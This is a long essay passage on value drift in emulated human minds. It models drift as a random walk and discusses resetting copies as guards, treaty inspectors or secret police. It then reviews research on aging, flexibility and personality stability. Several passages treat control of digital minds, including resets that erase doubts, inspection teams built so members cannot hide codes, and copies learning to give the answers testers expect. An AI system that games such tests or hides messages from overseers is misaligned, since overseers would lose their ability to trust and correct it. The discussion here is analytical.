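Starting from a fixed template harms a guard's work less than a researcher's, but the harm could still be serious. A guard who cannot remember an attack may fall for it again. An intruder who finds a trick that works on one copy can try it on all of them, and a thief who has the saved state can rehearse attacks on it as often as the owner tested it.

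Written notes could carry some lessons forward. Holden Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, imagines people making temporary copies that study a question in depth and then summarise their findings for the original. Guards could leave handover notes in the same way. At 250 words a minute, an hour's reading at the start of each shift would cover 15,000 words, which is enough to list known tricks but far too little to convey ten years of practice. Supervisors can at least read the notes, unlike changes in a copy's synapses. But a copy that came to resent the resets could use the notes to argue its case to successors who share its temperament, and each of them could add to the argument.

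### A random walk with resets

A simple model shows how much drift a cap prevents. It is only an illustration, with arbitrary units, since nobody has measured drift in an emulation. Suppose that each subjective year shifts a copy's values by a typical amount of 1 unit, in a direction unrelated to earlier shifts. Some shifts cancel others, so the distance from the starting point grows more slowly than time:

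typical drift = √(subjective years)

A copy that runs for a century without a cap typically ends up 10 units from where it began. If every run is capped at one year and starts from the same saved state, a copy's typical drift never exceeds 1 unit, however long the programme lasts. But if the operator uses each copy as the template for the next, to keep what it has learned, the hundredth copy finishes with a hundred years of accumulated shifts. Its typical drift is then 10 units, the same as after an uncapped century.

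Drift depends on how many years of experience the template accumulates across renewals. If an operator renews the template only once a decade, from a copy that has run for one year, the template accumulates ten years of experience per century and drifts by about 3.2 units. The cap prevents drift only to the extent that the operator discards what the copies learn.

The benefit of a fixed template is greater than typical drift suggests, because the most dangerous copies are the unusual ones. Suppose the shifts follow a bell curve along a single dimension, and a copy becomes dangerous once it has moved 5 units in either direction. About one in 1.7 million copies would be that far out after a year, compared with 62 percent after a century without a cap.

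The results also depend heavily on the assumption that each year's shift is independent of the others. The table compares it with two alternatives.

| How the yearly shifts combine | Drift after 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values return 10 percent of the way to their starting point each year | 1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Each shift is independent | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Every shift is in the same direction | 1 | 10 | 100 |

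Guard duty might push all guards in the same direction, perhaps towards suspicion. A century of it would then do ten times as much damage as it would if the shifts were independent. If people instead tend to return to a settled character, a century-long run would drift barely further than a ten-year one, and a cap of several decades would achieve almost nothing.

An operator could try to keep the learning and remove the drift by testing each new template. After running a thousand copies for a year, the operator would choose as the next template one that had learned the job but still scored close to the original. But if values can move along many equally important dimensions and the tests eliminate drift along half of them, the hundredth template will still be about 7 units away. Keeping it to 1 unit would require tests that covered 99 percent of the dimensions. Repeated selection would also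 favour copies that had learned to give the expected answers.

The model leaves out one drawback of keeping the same template forever. The world keeps changing, so each new copy would need a longer briefing than the last. If the economy doubled every month, as in Hanson's scenario, a copy started from a state saved a year ago would remember an economy about four thousand times smaller.

Research would suffer most from short runs. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, considers a group that develops emulation four years ahead of its rivals. At 1,000 times human speed, the group would have four thousand subjective years to design safety measures for artificial intelligence. In the random-walk model, researchers who ran the whole time would drift about 63 units. One-year runs from a fixed state would limit the drift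 to 1 unit, but no researcher would have more than a year's experience beyond the template's. They would have to learn everything else from documents, and eventually a year would be too short to read what they needed.

### Inspectors and secret police

Short runs would be as useful to a tyrant as to a constitutional government. Shulman describes an army, bureaucracy and police force made up of billions of copies with matching values, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. Such a force could suppress weapons of mass destruction, regulate experiments on emulations or uphold a liberal democratic constitution. It could also impose what he calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

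His most detailed example is a treaty between two states that distrust each other and want to restrict a dangerous technology. Each state's government consists of copies from its own lineage. The two lineages would form joint inspection teams, which would run inside an open-source program designed to prevent tampering. All members could check the team's sensory feeds, and each could raise the alarm independently. Messages would have to be public and short enough to prevent members from hiding codes in them.

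The teams would also return regularly to their saved states. As with police spurs, the reset would make them forget what they saw, so neither country need fear that the inspectors would use it to help plan an attack. The right run length would depend on how fast inspectors learn military secrets, and might be much shorter than value drift alone would require.

Shulman thinks enough of these agreements could join many superorganisms into a single global power, able to restrain the competition that spreads risky alterations. He accepts that such a power might have objectionable values, so he wants people to select, test and cultivate the first emulations carefully.

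Salamon says that an emulation that comes to feel differently can "reboot from disk", and that Big Brother could use the same method to keep its goals in place. She compares careful roles for repeatedly tested emulations to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. She says emulations would allow much closer control than any prison does, although moral objections might prevent it.

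Tests of this kind measure loyalty to whatever the testers choose, and a reset erases second thoughts along with corruption. A copy that restarts every morning has only a day to come to doubt its orders, whereas a human police officer may come to doubt orders he has followed for years.

Resetting the guards doesn't stop the values of the ruler they are loyal to from drifting. After a century in the random-walk model, the guards are within about 1 unit of their tested values, but a ruler who runs without a cap is typically 10 units from the person they were loyal to. A ruler who wanted to prevent this would have to accept resets too.

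### Resetting a whole society

Karnofsky worries about resets that cover an entire community. In his example, a community of "digital people" forms a government, which turns authoritarian and repeals basic rights. Its leader then reprograms the virtual environment so that whenever a change in who holds power is about to happen, the software blocks it or returns the community to an earlier state. Only someone outside could then intervene, and the server might be light years away. Karnofsky also notes that the same technique could permanently protect human rights.

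Such a regime would largely avoid the trade-off between learning and stability. Shulman's resets follow a schedule and erase everything a copy has learned since the save. In Karnofsky's example, a reset happens only when something threatens the regime, so the residents could keep learning engineering or medicine for centuries if no threat arose.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky gives several reasons why powerful rulers of the past could not make their societies permanent. Rulers died, and new generations with different values replaced the old. Rulers could monitor only a little of what happened, and changes in climate and shortages of resources upset their plans. He argues that digital people and advanced technology could remove each of these causes of change. He considers attack by other societies, another source of change, the most likely to remain, but even that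 could disappear if one power gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if space settlements proved easier to defend than to attack.

Karnofsky also points out that a society that rejects lock-in can still adopt it later, whereas a few years under a government that wants it may be enough to make it permanent. If, for illustration, an open society had a 1 percent chance of adopting lock-in during each generation, its chance of remaining open for a hundred generations would be only about 37 percent. Emulations running at high speed could live through that many generations in a few calendar years. The chance would be higher for a society that took deliberate measures to stay open, which Karnofsky also considers possible. He calls his treatment of lock-in under-developed and says he is far from confident in it.

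A government that already resets its guards would have many of the tools for this kind of lock-in, including tested states and software to restore them. One precaution, along the lines of Shulman's joint inspection teams, is to divide control of the saved states so that no single party can choose or replace them. But all the parties would then have to agree before anyone could correct a template that turned out to have the wrong values.

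## Laboratory studies of aging and mental rigidity

A cap meant to prevent rigidity should be set at the age when a mind starts losing its ability to learn and change its habits. Psychologists have looked for this loss in older adults for decades, mostly with short tasks in which the rules keep changing. Older adults are clearly slower and make more mistakes than younger ones, but it is much less clear that they cling to old rules.

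### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Fluid intelligence is the ability to process new information, for example by reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. Crystallized intelligence is acquired knowledge, such as a vocabulary or a trade. Munnell's *Understanding the Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Age* reports that reaction speed and working memory (the ability to hold a small amount of information in mind and use it) start to weaken on average in the thirties or forties. By the fifties and sixties, noticeable declines in fluid intelligence are widespread. Crystallized intelligence holds steady or grows into the seventies and eighties, except in people with a cognitive impairment.

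The loss of speed with age is large. In the Digit Symbol Substitution Test, people use a key that pairs digits with symbols to fill in as many symbols as they can in a limited time. *Adult Age and Digit Symbol Substitution Performance*, a meta-analysis of 141 studies from 1986 to 2002, found an average gap of 2.07 standard deviations between younger and older adults. If scores follow a bell curve, the average older adult does worse than about 98 percent of younger adults. On a timed task, slowness of this size can easily be mistaken for inflexibility.

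### Switching between tasks

In a typical task-switching experiment, participants see a coloured shape and a cue telling them to report either its colour or its shape. In some blocks of trials the task never changes, while in mixed blocks it can change on any trial. People are slower in mixed blocks even when the task repeats, and researchers call this delay the global switch cost. The local switch cost is the further delay, within a mixed block, when the task has just changed. It comes closer to measuring what most people mean by flexibility.

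*A systematic review of task-switching in healthy older adults* (He, Walsh and Aimola Davies, 2026) covered 85 studies with an average of 67 participants. In response times, older adults had larger global costs than younger adults in 18 of 19 comparisons and larger local costs in 20 of 27. In accuracy, their global costs were larger in 6 of 9 comparisons and their local costs in 8 of 12. The researchers still call the overall pattern inconsistent because the experiments used such different tasks, cues and measures.

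Meta-analyses give less support to the idea that aging harms task switching itself. *Aging and Task Switching* (Wasylyshyn, Verhaeghen and Sliwinski, 2011) pooled 26 articles and found a marked age deficit in global switching but no specific deficit in local switching. *The effect of age on task switching* (Chen and Hsieh, 2023) updated the analysis and again found no impairment specific to switching, only slower responses across all conditions. It also found signs of publication bias.

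Most studies can find larger local switch costs in older adults even if switching itself is unimpaired. Suppose a young adult takes 1,000 milliseconds to repeat a task and 1,200 to switch. An older adult who takes 50 percent longer at everything would take 1,500 and 1,800. The switch cost grows from 200 to 300 milliseconds, although switching still takes 20 percent longer than repeating. Studies that compare raw costs would report an age difference in flexibility, while the meta-analyses test whether the cost exceeds what general slowing predicts.

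The global cost may have a different explanation. The review *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* attributes it partly to the effort of keeping two sets of instructions in working memory.

Radović, Kübler and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive flexibility in aging*, suspected that earlier experiments had used tasks that were too easy and older participants who were too young. They tested 133 people aged 64 to 97 and 36 young adults. Participants saw a two-digit number and used its colour to determine what to do with the digits, such as add or subtract them. Easy blocks used two rules and difficult blocks used four.

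| Age group | Average response time | Local switch cost | Cost as a share of response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–33 | 1,457 ms | 134 ms | 9% |
| 64–72 | 2,310 ms | 373 ms | 16% |
| 73–80 | 2,594 ms | 455 ms | 18% |
| 82–97 | 3,479 ms | 383 ms | 11% |

Each older group had a larger switch cost than the young group, by between 1 and 1.9 standard deviations. The gap averaged 92 milliseconds with two rules and 453 milliseconds with four. This is the best recent evidence that aging impairs switching beyond general slowing. But between ages 64 and 97, response times rose by about 60 milliseconds per year, while switch costs did not measurably rise. The error rate was 5 percent in the young group and 25 percent in the oldest, but switching added no more errors for the old than for the young.

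If experience gradually made minds rigid, switch costs should have kept rising after 64. However, the sample could have distorted this result. The young participants were university students and the older ones came from a survey of a city's population, so the groups may differ in more than age. People who can visit a laboratory at ninety are also probably fitter than most, which could hide a late decline.

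Older adults may also switch tasks less often because they prefer to. In two experiments that He and colleagues reviewed, participants chose when to switch, and older adults switched less often to keep their performance up. An employer could mistake this preference for rigidity.

### Sorting cards when the rule changes

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, number or shape and learn only whether each choice was correct. After a run of correct choices, the rule changes without warning. People who keep using the old rule make perseverative errors, the most direct laboratory measure of rigidity. Set-loss errors, in which people abandon a rule that still works, are closer to lapses of attention.

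In *Executive Functions in Aging*, Caso and Cooper (2021) gave a 64-card version to 25 younger adults (average age 27) and 25 older adults (average age 71). The older group made 20.9 errors on average, compared with 17.0 for the younger group. The older group made more set-loss errors (1.48 compared with 0.64, a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations) and more perseverative errors (13.3 compared with 11.3, roughly 0.4 standard deviations). Caso and Cooper conclude that the extra errors came mostly from losing track of the rule or failing to work it out. However, a comparison of two groups of 25 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed a modest rise in perseveration.

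Earlier results on age and perseveration conflict. Caso and Cooper report that one study found more perseveration in people over 60, another found no increase in people over 70, and a third found an increase only after 80. In the meta-analysis *Age-related differences in performance on the Wisconsin card sorting test*, Rhodes (2004) suggested schooling as the explanation, since better-educated people tend to perseverate less. In a study of women over 70, those with fewer than twelve years of education made more perseverative errors than better-educated women of the same age. Long experience is hard to blame for this difference, because the better-educated women had lived just as long.

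Even a clear rise in perseveration might have a cause other than inflexibility. A person who has forgotten the last few results cannot tell that the rule has changed. Hartman, Bolton and Fehnel (2001), in *Accounting for age differences on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, ran two experiments and traced the extra errors to reduced working memory in some of the older adults. Head, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Age differences in perseveration*, tested and scanned 117 healthy adults. Perseveration increased with age, but declines in processing speed and other functions statistically accounted for the whole increase.

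A drawing test also shows little change with age. People join dots to make as many different designs as they can, and each repeated design counts as a perseverative error. In *Reference Data for the Ruff Figural Fluency Test*, the median number of repeats ranged only from six to eight across age groups, and people in their late thirties had the same median as people in their early seventies.

### When a good choice stops paying

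Reversal learning tests whether people give up a choice that used to succeed. *Convergent Validity of Experimental Cognitive Tests in a Large Community Sample* describes a version in which participants repeatedly choose between two abstract patterns. The better pattern in a pair may be correct on only 80 percent of trials, so the feedback is often misleading. Once participants have learned which patterns to choose, the correct answers reverse for half of the pairs.

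In *Older adults fail to form stable task representations during model-based reversal inference*, participants had to infer which of two "seasons" was in force. Older adults did better than younger ones in the first six trials after a change, when a rigid learner would do worst, but they did worse in the next six, and overall accuracy did not differ. The researchers suggest that the older adults never fully settled on one season, which made a change easier to notice but consistent choices harder. A supervisor would have more reason to complain about unreliability than about stubbornness. The study was small, with 44 participants judging from its statistics, and the effect only just reached significance.

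A related measure is the learning rate, which describes how far one new result moves a person's expectation:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

*Expecting the unexpected*, a review of learning under uncertainty, includes an experiment in which 34 adults aged 61 to 76 had lower learning rates than young adults and made more errors. A person with a lower learning rate changes their estimate less after each outcome. If someone expects a reward 80 percent of the time and receives nothing, a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the estimate to 40 percent, while a rate of 0.2 lowers it to 64 percent.

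Older adults' low learning rates are evidence of slower revision, but children aged 7 to 11 in the same experiment also had low rates, and long experience cannot explain theirs. A low rate can also be sensible when feedback is noisy, because someone who reacts strongly to every result will keep abandoning good choices.

Petrova (2026), in *When do humans reach their psychological peak?*, reports that older adults are much more willing than younger adults to give up a failing project they have already put time or money into. An old emulation with this trait would be easier than a young one to move off an obsolete project.

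### A peak between 55 and 60

Employers care about more than flexibility. In 2025 the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski published an index in the journal *Intelligence* that combines 16 traits into one score for each age. The traits include reasoning, memory span, knowledge, moral reasoning and the main dimensions of personality. The psychologists took data from large existing studies, converted the results to a common scale and calculated a weighted sum (Gignac 2025, *Worried about turning 60?*). Overall functioning peaked between 55 and 60, began to fall at about 65 and fell faster after 75.

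Petrova describes two sets of weights for an index. The conventional version gives 55 percent to standard intelligence tests and 45 percent to personality. The comprehensive version gives less to both and adds skills such as financial literacy, emotional intelligence and cognitive flexibility. The conventional index peaks near age 60 and the comprehensive one between 55 and 60, so the choice between them has little effect on the peak age.

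Both the conventional and the comprehensive versions of the index give substantial weight to traits that improve for decades. More extreme weights would greatly change the age at which the index peaks. By Gignac's figures, an index of reasoning and processing speed alone would start falling in the mid-twenties, while an index of emotional stability alone would peak at about 75. With the comprehensive weights, 85-year-olds score about as high as 18-year-olds, but with the conventional weights they score far lower. An employer who wanted to replace workers once they functioned no better than an 18-year-old would therefore wait until about 85 under the comprehensive weights and act earlier under the conventional ones.

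The index is a poor guide to rigidity because it lets strengths offset weaknesses. In the underlying data, cognitive flexibility and the desire to think hard both decline with age, but gains in conscientiousness and knowledge outweigh these declines until late midlife. A single peak also hides large differences between abilities. Scientific American's *When Does Intelligence Peak?* cites research by Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine on 48,537 people, and notes that there may be no age at which people perform best on most cognitive tasks.

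Workplace studies consistently find that many workers can offset a loss of fluid intelligence. The Center for Retirement Research's *Inside the Minds of Older Workers* summarizes a decade of research showing that workers in their fifties and sixties are generally as productive as their younger colleagues. Older pharmacists, for example, take longer to process information about new drug interactions but make up for it with decades of knowledge. Workers who can no longer cope may already have left their jobs, so these comparisons probably overstate somewhat how productive people remain as they age.

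Air traffic control is an exception. In a 2009 simulation, young controllers took six seconds to reroute two planes on a collision course. Older controllers took ten seconds, as did young people with no experience. Older people with no experience took twenty. An emulation that kept youthful speed while gaining a controller's experience might avoid this trade-off between speed and experience.

### Why studies disagree about when decline begins

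Estimates of when mental decline begins differ by decades, partly because researchers use two designs with opposite biases. A cross-sectional study tests 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds in the same year. The older group usually had less schooling and worse health care when young, which explains some of the gap in scores and makes decline appear to begin earlier than it does. A longitudinal study tests the same people at 30 and again at 60. People improve on tests they have taken before, and those in poor health tend to drop out, so decline appears to begin later than it does.

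Suppose aging lowers a test score by 4 points between ages 30 and 60. If people born thirty years later score 6 points higher for other reasons, a cross-sectional study will find a 10-point decline. If practice adds 3 points, a longitudinal study will find a 1-point decline.

On the dot-joining test, *Longitudinal Study of Performance on the Ruff Figural Fluency Test* found that the number of repeated designs did not depend on age at the first session. The number rose over three sessions, and people in their late thirties repeated two more designs on average than at the start. However, the ratio of errors did not change, which suggests that people drew more designs with practice. Someone who looked only at the number of repeats might have concluded that adults under forty were becoming rigid.

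Gignac and Zajenkowski relied mainly on cross-sectional data, and Radović and her co-authors also compared different people at one time, so both studies may exaggerate how much aging itself changes a person.

Emulations would make better subjects for research on aging. An operator could save a copy's state every subjective year, start a branch from each saved state, then test and delete each branch. All the branches would share one childhood, none would have practised the test, and none could drop out. If deleting the branches were acceptable, the operator could find the age at which a particular mind began to learn more slowly.

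### Which causes an emulation would inherit

The losses found in the laboratory could have several causes in the aging brain, and an emulation would suffer further damage only from processes that its modellers copied. Caso and Cooper point to shrinkage of the prefrontal cortex, which helps control behaviour, and to falling levels of chemical messengers such as dopamine, which helps the brain learn from success and failure. They imitated older adults in a computer model of card sorting by lowering two learning parameters, one linked to the cortex and one to deeper structures that help select actions. The model then responded less to feedback and took longer to change its behaviour.

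An emulation's engineers could in principle raise such parameters again. But the fit does not prove that low settings slow older people down. Caso and Cooper also found that stronger executive control could partly make up for weaker learning in the model, so different faults might produce similar behaviour.

Damage to white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, could explain slowness on many tasks at once. Myelin, a fatty coating on this wiring, speeds up its signals. In a computer model of the aging prefrontal cortex, Ibañez, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) linked myelin damage to working memory failures. Modellers could give an emulation the signal delays of a young brain. Lost synapses would be harder to restore, because a scan of an old brain would not show what they had stored.

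Damaged blood vessels contribute too, since the brain needs a constant supply of oxygen. The Center for Retirement Research attributes about a tenth of dementia cases to vascular disease. An emulation has no blood supply, so this kind of damage would stop accumulating once the brain was scanned.

These repairs might remove most of the rigidity that the laboratory tasks measure. If slow processing accounts for the rise in perseveration, as Head and her co-authors found, and worn tissue accounts for the slow processing, then long experience isn't needed to explain any of that rise. Both premises are uncertain. Head's analysis shows that the declines occur together in the same people, not that restoring speed would restore flexibility. Some of the slowness might also come from having more memories to search, which youthful tissue would not fix.

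Other changes look more like preferences or lessons from experience than damage. Older adults choose to switch tasks less often, seek out fewer mental challenges and waste less on failing projects. A copy might develop all these traits even if its brain never deteriorated, and an employer would welcome only some of them.

The tasks may also miss the kind of rigidity that matters most for a cap. Sorting cards by colour is not a long-held habit, so people don't have to break one to give up that rule. The Stroop test comes closer to testing a real habit, because people must name the ink colour of a printed word while ignoring the word itself. A study that Caso and Cooper cite found adults aged 64 to 87 more prone to this interference than young adults, whereas *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* reports no reliable age effects. Neither result shows how hard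 it would be to give up a professional method after two centuries of success with it.

### Beyond the oldest participant

The oldest participant in the 85 task-switching studies was 97, and nobody has lived much past 120. In people, experience and bodily wear also accumulate together. Animal studies help a little to separate them. An old rat has an aged brain but only about two years of experience, and in *Characterisation of behaviours relevant to apathy syndrome in the aged male rat* aged rats did no worse than younger ones at reversal learning. A fast emulation would instead have centuries of experience and no aging tissue, a combination no animal has ever had.

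Extending the trends from human studies would not establish whether much older emulations become mentally rigid. In the experiment by Radović and colleagues, response times rose by 60 milliseconds per year of age. At that rate, they would average about seven seconds at age 150 and sixteen at 300, but much of that slowing may come from the body. Their figures for switch costs with four rules are compatible with anything from a fall of 8 milliseconds per year to a rise of 13. Between the older participants' average age of 75 and an age of 300, the cost could disappear or grow by nearly three seconds. These projections also assume that the trends are linear. A mind might learn well for two centuries and then run out of room for new memories, and no test of people under 100 would reveal this in advance.

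Aging research therefore offers no direct support for Hanson's estimate of a few subjective centuries, or for a cap at 150 or 300 subjective years. Shorter caps could be based partly on human evidence. After a fifty-year run, the engineer scanned at forty would have ninety years of memory, and researchers have tested ninety-year-olds, though only in old bodies. Eight subjective years later, she would be older than anyone in those experiments.

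## Long-term surveys of personality and values across adulthood

Card-sorting and task-switching tests measure how people handle a new rule, but they don't measure values. The best human evidence on value drift comes from panel studies, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions again after years or decades. These studies show that adults keep changing, mostly slowly and often in the same direction as each other.

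### Two ways to measure change

Mean-level change is the shift in a group's average score. Rank-order stability is how well people keep their places relative to one another. Researchers express it as the correlation between scores at two times. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept their relative position, and 0 means the first scores do not help predict the second.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla score 3, 5 and 7 on a trust scale at thirty. If they score 4, 6 and 8 at sixty, the average has risen by a point and their ranking is unchanged. If they instead score 7, 5 and 3, the average is the same, although Ana and Carla have each changed by four points.

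An operator of emulations would need both measures. Mean-level change happens to most people, so the operator could forecast it. Changes in rank order come from individuals departing from the common trend, which is harder to forecast. If the spread of scores in a group stays the same, the typical size of these departures, in standard deviations, is

individual shift = √(2 × (1 − correlation))

A correlation of 0.92 looks almost perfect, but it leaves room for a typical shift of 0.4 standard deviations.

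### Personality from 15 to 90

Most of this research uses the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, the opposite of emotional stability). Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer (2006), in *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course*, pooled 92 samples and found that people became more conscientious, emotionally stable and socially dominant, especially between 20 and 40. Openness rose in adolescence and fell in old age, while agreeableness changed only in old age. *Basic or Adaptation*, a paper on measuring agency, puts the overall shift towards maturity at about one standard deviation, most of it in late adolescence and early adulthood.

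Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Stability and Change*, repeated the analysis with studies published since 2005, using data on mean-level change in 242,542 people. The total changes were slightly smaller than earlier estimates, except for emotional stability, which rose throughout life and by more than earlier analyses had found.

In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) combined eight panels from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with 166,971 participants. Their estimates can be used to check Hanson's expectation that older emulations will be more trusting, composed, agreeable, conscientious and open.

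| Trait | Hanson's forecast for older emulations | Average human change from 15 to 90, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | higher | +0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | higher | +0.48 |
| Neuroticism | lower | −0.40 |
| Openness | higher | −0.54 |
| Extraversion | none | −0.78 |

The human data support three of the four forecasts, though the rise in agreeableness is small. The exception is openness, which Roberts and his co-authors found declines in old age, whereas Hanson forecast a rise. He could still be right about a worker near the peak age of fifty, but the same worker at ninety would probably be less open than at twenty. Openness is also the closest of the five traits to what an employer means by flexibility, so its decline fits Hanson's forecast that old workers become inflexible better than his forecast that they become more open.

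Extraversion falls the most. Hanson expects the most productive emulations, and therefore the most copied, to be extraverts, so running them for a long time might reduce one of the traits employers chose them for.

The table compares only the two ends of life. Wright and colleagues also added up the size of each year's change, regardless of direction. By this measure, the average person's conscientiousness moves 1.9 standard deviations between ages 15 and 90, four times the net change, because it sometimes falls as well as rises. The sum is probably somewhat too large, since random errors in the yearly estimates add to it rather than cancel out. Even so, an operator who tested a copy only at the start and end of a long run could miss most of the changes in its personality.

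Supervisors may also expect too little change. When the same researchers asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, participants rated the Big Five more stable than nearly all the others, including self-esteem, health and income. They expected extraversion to change the least of any characteristic, although its net change was the largest of the Big Five.

### When people stop changing places

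*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) gives the classic estimates of rank-order stability. It uses 3,217 correlations from 152 studies, adjusted to a common interval of 6.7 years. The formula above converts these correlations into individual shifts. Some of the apparent change is noise, because questionnaires are imprecise. The last column assumes, for illustration, that noise accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores.

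| Age | Correlation over 6.7 years | Individual shift | Individual shift without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| College years | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 50 to 70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

By these figures, a student departs from the common trend about twice as far as someone in their fifties or sixties over the same period. Removing the noise widens this gap, because noise makes up a larger share of older people's smaller shifts.

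In their newer meta-analysis, Bleidorn and colleagues also found that stability rises in early life, but unlike the older analyses, theirs showed little further increase after age 25. They explain that the older analyses sorted studies into age groups, and that some of the estimates, especially for old age, rested on only a handful of studies. The newer result therefore deserves more weight. If it is right, a thirty-year-old mind is about as settled relative to its peers as a sixty-year-old one, even though the average thirty-year-old is still becoming more conscientious.

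*The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) reports that several studies found that stability declines again in old age, but others did not. If the decline is real and comes from illness, an emulation might avoid it.

### What people value

Traits describe how people tend to behave, and values describe what they think is important. Most researchers use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main oppositions. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others), and openness to change (independence and stimulation) opposes conservation (tradition, conformity and security). Hedonism, the remaining value, belongs partly to self-enhancement and partly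 to openness to change.

Adults' values seem to be about as stable as their personalities, at least over a few years. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 for three years and found that they largely kept their places relative to one another. The exception was conservation among women, which was most stable at age 50 and less stable afterwards. Older participants placed more weight on the welfare of others and on tradition, while younger ones cared more about status and independence.

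*Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, a longitudinal study, found similar trends within individuals. Materialism and pure self-interest declined, while concern for the group increased. Rank-order stability over three years was nearly as high as it is for personality traits.

Values are less settled at the start of adulthood. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016) compared how each participant ordered the ten values at three points over eight years. For three quarters of the participants, the correlation was above 0.45 between the first and second orderings and above 0.61 between the second and third. Their priorities were becoming more stable, but the other quarter still had correlations low enough in the later interval to allow considerable reordering.

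Testers can detect more change in values when they measure them more finely. Gvirtz and colleagues tried to predict the ages of 80,814 people from a twenty-question values test, part of an online quiz that matched people with Star Wars characters. Scores on the four broad groups of values explained 4 percent of the variation in age, the ten basic values explained 10 percent, and the twenty separate answers explained 12 percent. Broad scores lose information because they average values that move in opposite directions. With other values held equal, older people cared less about achievement but more about power, and both count as self-enhancement. An operator who checked copies only for broad changes in self-enhancement might miss a copy losing interest in success and gaining interest in leading others.

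The quiz does not show how much any individual changed, because each person took it once. Participants' average age was 27.5, so the results for older people are less certain.

Political attitudes are also mostly stable, with a slight shift to the right. The Michigan Youth-Parent Socialization Panel Study followed Americans through much of adulthood, and their party loyalties and ideology changed little. When people did shift, liberals were more likely to become conservative than the reverse. Chicago Booth's *There Are Two Americas, and Age Is the Divider* reports a stronger trend. In American surveys from 1974 to 2018, people on average moved steadily to the right until retirement age.

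### Age, generation and history

An older person may differ from a younger one because of age, because they belong to different generations, or because of the times they have lived through. Researchers call these age, cohort and period effects. They are hard to separate because

age = survey year − birth year

Any two of age, birth year and survey year determine the third, so researchers can't change one while holding the other two constant. A panel study holds birth year constant by following the same people, but they all live through the same history as they age. If a whole country becomes more conservative over thirty years, everyone in the panel may seem to have become more conservative because they aged.

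Comparing age groups can mislead us about how openness changes with age. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* describes two very large online surveys from the same project that used the same questionnaire. Older adults were less open than younger ones in the 1998–2000 data, but more open in the 2003–2009 data. The effects of aging can hardly have reversed in a few years, so the difference more likely came from who took the online tests or from differences between generations. Studies with conventionally recruited samples have consistently found lower openness at older ages.

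The analysis of Chicago Booth's political data used synthetic cohorts. It compared people born in the same five-year span across successive surveys, although each survey questioned different individuals. This method separates the effects of aging from those of generation better than a single survey can, but it doesn't separate the effects of aging from those of national trends.

Wright and colleagues separate the effects of age, generation and survey year by assuming that long, smooth trends come from age, while generations and survey years cause irregular departures from those trends. If each generation had been slightly more open than the one before, their estimate for age could have included part of that difference.

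The equation would not hold for emulations, because their subjective age need not follow the calendar. Comparing copies of one saved state run at different speeds, as suggested earlier for Hanson's workers, would therefore also help separate the effects of age from those of current events.

### Settled early or open for life?

According to the impressionable years hypothesis, people form their basic attitudes in adolescence and early adulthood and mostly keep them. The opposing view, lifelong openness, is that people continue to revise their attitudes in response to new information or circumstances. Both views allow someone's answers to vary from one survey to the next, but they differ over whether a change lasts.

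Kiley's dissertation, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, distinguishes a "settled dispositions" model, in which changes are temporary and people return to a baseline, from an "active updating" model, in which changes persist. Interviewing the same people three times can help distinguish the two. Suppose answers correlate at 0.7 between the first and second interviews, and also between the second and third. If people keep updating and each change persists, the correlation between the first and third should be about 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If they vary around a fixed baseline, it should still be about 0.7.

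In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) applied this idea to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the large US General Social Survey. The pattern was complex but fitted settled dispositions somewhat better than active updating. Careless answers could account for part of that support, because a mistake in the second interview usually disappears by the third and looks like a return to baseline.

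If dispositions settle, value drift would be less of a concern, because minds that return to a baseline hardly need a cap on subjective lifetime like the one in the earlier random-walk model.

But the survey followed each person for only four years, which is too short to reveal slow change. At the average rate that Wright and her co-authors found, openness would fall by only 0.03 standard deviations in that time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) objects more broadly that evidence for stability comes from short panels, while a growing number of studies with longer panels find changes after major life transitions. It proposes a combined model in which early experience has lasting effects but people can still adapt later.

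The two models predict very different things over longer periods. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) uses early data on repeated personality tests to estimate a correlation of 0.96 over one year and 0.65 over ten, assuming a constant rate of change. If that rate continued, the correlation would be about 0.12 after fifty years and 0.01 after a century, so you could tell almost nothing about someone's current place among their peers from their original one. Replication Index cautions that the assumption may be wrong and may understate long-term stability. If people have a settled baseline, the correlation should level off well above zero.

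### Why younger minds might drift faster

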